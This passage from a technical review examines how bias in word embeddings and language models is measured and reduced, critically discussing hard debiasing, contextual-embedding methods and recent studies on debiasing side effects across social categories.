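The arithmetic of hard debiasing probably explains much of this increase. The answer to the analogy is the word most similar to health − man + woman. After equalising, the difference between "woman" and "man" lies entirely in the bias direction, where neutralised words have no component. Adding this difference can therefore raise the similarity scores only of words that still have a component there, which are mainly the words on the defining list. If "woman" and another word on the list both have a component of 0.5 and "man" has −0.5, the other word's score rises by 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Few neutral words are similar enough to "health" to match that gain.

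The answers fit this explanation. Debiased GPT-2 vectors gave "uncle" for every analogy with "man" and "woman", and debiased vectors from the software library spaCy gave "unemployed" for 10 of the 15 with "rich" and "poor". Both words are on the study's defining lists. "Uncle" is just a wrong answer, which may be why biased analogies didn't increase for gender. But the list for disability includes "unfit", "weakness" and "sickness". Neutralising leaves these words unchanged, and equalising can even move them closer to "disabled". The FCA's results are therefore a reason to be wary of putting derogatory words on a defining list, as well as of the method itself.

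Dwyer and colleagues concluded that no single measure fully captures bias, and that hard debiasing is unreliable and often damages the embedding. They did not test any applications but suggested that others study whether biased embeddings lead to biased chatbots.

### Words with many vectors

The three contextual models in the FCA study normally compute a word's vector from its sentence, but Dwyer and colleagues gave them single words, which often produced nonsense. In GPT-2, for example, the words that leaned most strongly in the two directions for disability included "quartered" and "excavators".

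A researcher measuring the gap for "muslim" in such a model has to choose the sentences first. The gap could be 0.20 in sentences about politics and −0.10 in sentences about food. With equal numbers of each, the mean would be 0.05, so an average can hide gaps in opposite directions even for a single word.

Researchers have tried to solve this problem in several ways. The Sentence Encoder Association Test compares the vectors of whole template sentences, such as "This is …". *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) recommends comparing the vector of the word itself, because the rest of the sentence can obscure bias. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) uses the probabilities BERT assigns to words that could fill a blank, instead of distances. A fourth method samples thousands of real sentences and reports a distribution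 of WEAT effect sizes.

Husse and Spitz compared these four methods on eight bias tests in up to five models and found that small choices could change the results completely:

- In BERT, the scores from sentence vectors and word vectors had a correlation of −0.44 across the eight tests, compared with 0.84 in an older model, ELMo.
- In GPT-2, a test about race and gender changed from −0.19 to 0.48, apparently because they used compound words such as "fried-chicken" in full where the original study had shortened them to "chicken".
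- A programming error had made earlier studies use vectors for characters instead of words in ELMo. Correcting it changed the word-vector score for gender and careers from −0.10 to 1.41.

The last correction brought the score close to the 1.43 that Husse and Spitz obtained from real sentences. They found that results from different studies generally agreed better once they had fixed such errors. Some choices proved unimportant, such as how to combine the pieces when a model splits a long word. But they couldn't say whether templates or real sentences are better, and a study of "muslim" would have to settle that first.

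No one appears to have applied a word-level Bayesian analysis to a contextual model. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak applied theirs only to static embeddings. In 2024, *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* introduced a method that calculates intervals for bias scores from how often words occur together in the training text, but the method is for GloVe vectors, which are also static.

In principle, the model described earlier needs only one more term, for the effect of a sentence s on the protected word p:

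distance(p, w, s) = (mean for p and the set containing w) + u[w] + v[p, s] + error

The spread of v[p, s] would show how much the distances of "muslim" depend on context. But with 10,000 sentences for each protected word, as in one of the methods above, and 300 comparison words, there would be 3 million distances for "muslim" alone.

### Associations and decisions in language models

In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested whether associations affect decisions in language models that answer in text. He used eight recent models and Chilean surnames, some of which are typical of the upper class. To measure associations, he had each model divide 100 probability points between outcomes such as attending a more or less prestigious university. To measure decisions, he had the models score invented applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships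 and legal aid, changing only the name.

Gemini 3.6 Flash associated upper-class surnames with high status 62 points more strongly than common surnames, but its decisions hardly differed between the two groups. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations, at 7 points, and was the only model with a statistically significant difference in decisions, though a small one. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20.

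With only eight models, this correlation is very uncertain, and the standard formula gives a 95% interval from about −0.59 to 0.79. A finer comparison, with 80 combinations of a model and a pair of surnames, gave a correlation of 0.07. But the decisions barely differed in any model, so there was little variation for the associations to predict. The study is good evidence that a strong association need not lead to a biased decision, but not that associations never matter.

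### Reducing one bias and increasing another

Two recent studies tested whether reducing one kind of bias in a language model increases others. They measured the models' responses to sentences and questions about social groups, rather than the distances of single words. Both treated religion as a single category, so results for religion could improve overall even if they got worse for Muslims.

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, applied four methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, aiming each method at gender, race, religion and profession in turn. They measured all four categories in each of the 160 experiments. Two methods subtract a bias direction from the model's internal vectors, much as neutralising does in an embedding. The third adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes, and the fourth, BiasEdit, changes some of the model's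 weights.

Each test item offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated continuation of a sentence. The stereotype score S is the percentage of items for which the model gives the stereotyped continuation a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one, so 50 is ideal. The coherence score L is the percentage for which it prefers at least one of these two to the unrelated continuation. The combined score is

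L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

The combined score improved significantly for the targeted category in 20.6% of the experiments and got significantly worse for the other categories in 31.5% of the measurements. Chand and colleagues conclude that debiasing made models significantly worse in most experiments, but these figures do not show that. On average, interventions aimed at race lowered the combined score by 1.7 points for race and 3.2 for profession.

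A lower combined score doesn't necessarily mean more stereotyping. If L falls from 90 to 70 while S improves from 60 to 55, the combined score falls from 72 to 63. The stereotype score is more informative here. BiasEdit lowered it for the targeted category in 72.5% of experiments, but the other three methods did so in only 35% to 45%. These figures are also imperfect, because a fall from 50 to 40 counts as a success although it moves the model away from the ideal score of 50.

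Some side effects were beneficial. The three largest reductions in stereotyping outside the targeted category all came from BiasEdit. Coherence rose in two of these cases but fell by more than 20% in the third. Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations from interventions aimed at other categories. These extremes may partly be noise, since religion had only 78 test items and one changed answer moves its stereotype score by 1.3 points.

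### Gender training and nine kinds of bias

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three models to give less biased answers about gender. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a chosen answer more probable relative to a rejected one. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about nine attributes, including gender.

In one question, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to say who is a good teacher. The correct answer is "Not answerable". In a second version, the male teacher has more experience and the female teacher has bad reviews, so the correct answer is the male teacher.

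With both versions combined, accuracy improved for every attribute in all three models, but results on the ambiguous questions alone were more mixed. The table shows the percentage of ambiguous questions answered correctly before and after training. The models had not seen the gender questions in training.

| Attribute | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 88.6 → 99.4 | 69.6 → 89.4 | 99.4 → 100 |
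| Race or ethnicity | 88.7 → 95.3 | 68.5 → 80.1 | 94.8 → 96.3 |
| Nationality | 89.5 → 93.7 | 65.9 → 69.2 | 89.9 → 93.0 |
| Age | 74.6 → 76.6 | 42.1 → 48.4 | 69.4 → 77.8 |
| Religion | 88.1 → 89.0 | 74.8 → 77.2 | 87.3 → 90.2 |
| Disability | 76.9 → 79.1 | 50.8 → 46.8 | 91.1 → 95.4 |
| Physical appearance | 88.8 → 77.8 | 57.6 → 43.3 | 88.1 → 85.7 |

Training on gender improved answers about race, nationality and age in all three models, but made answers about physical appearance significantly worse. In Llama, accuracy also fell significantly for disability and for sexual orientation (from 73.4% to 67.8%). The improvement for religion was statistically significant only in Qwen.

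The average improvement on ambiguous questions was 2.8 percentage points for Mistral, 3.7 for Llama and 2.9 for Qwen. These averages include the gender questions, including those used for training. Without the gender questions, the average improvement falls to 1.1 points for Mistral, 0.3 for Llama and about 2.1 for Qwen. The Qwen figure is calculated after correcting two starting values that don't match the study's overall results.

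The losses may not reflect more prejudice. When the questions included enough information to answer, accuracy for physical appearance rose from 47.3% to 72.5% in Mistral and from 68.0% to 88.2% in Llama. The models may have become more likely to name a person, which raises accuracy when the text supports an answer and lowers it when it doesn't. A wrong answer to an ambiguous question can also go against the stereotype, and Paraschou and colleagues report only accuracy, so we can't tell how many of the new mistakes were stereotyped.
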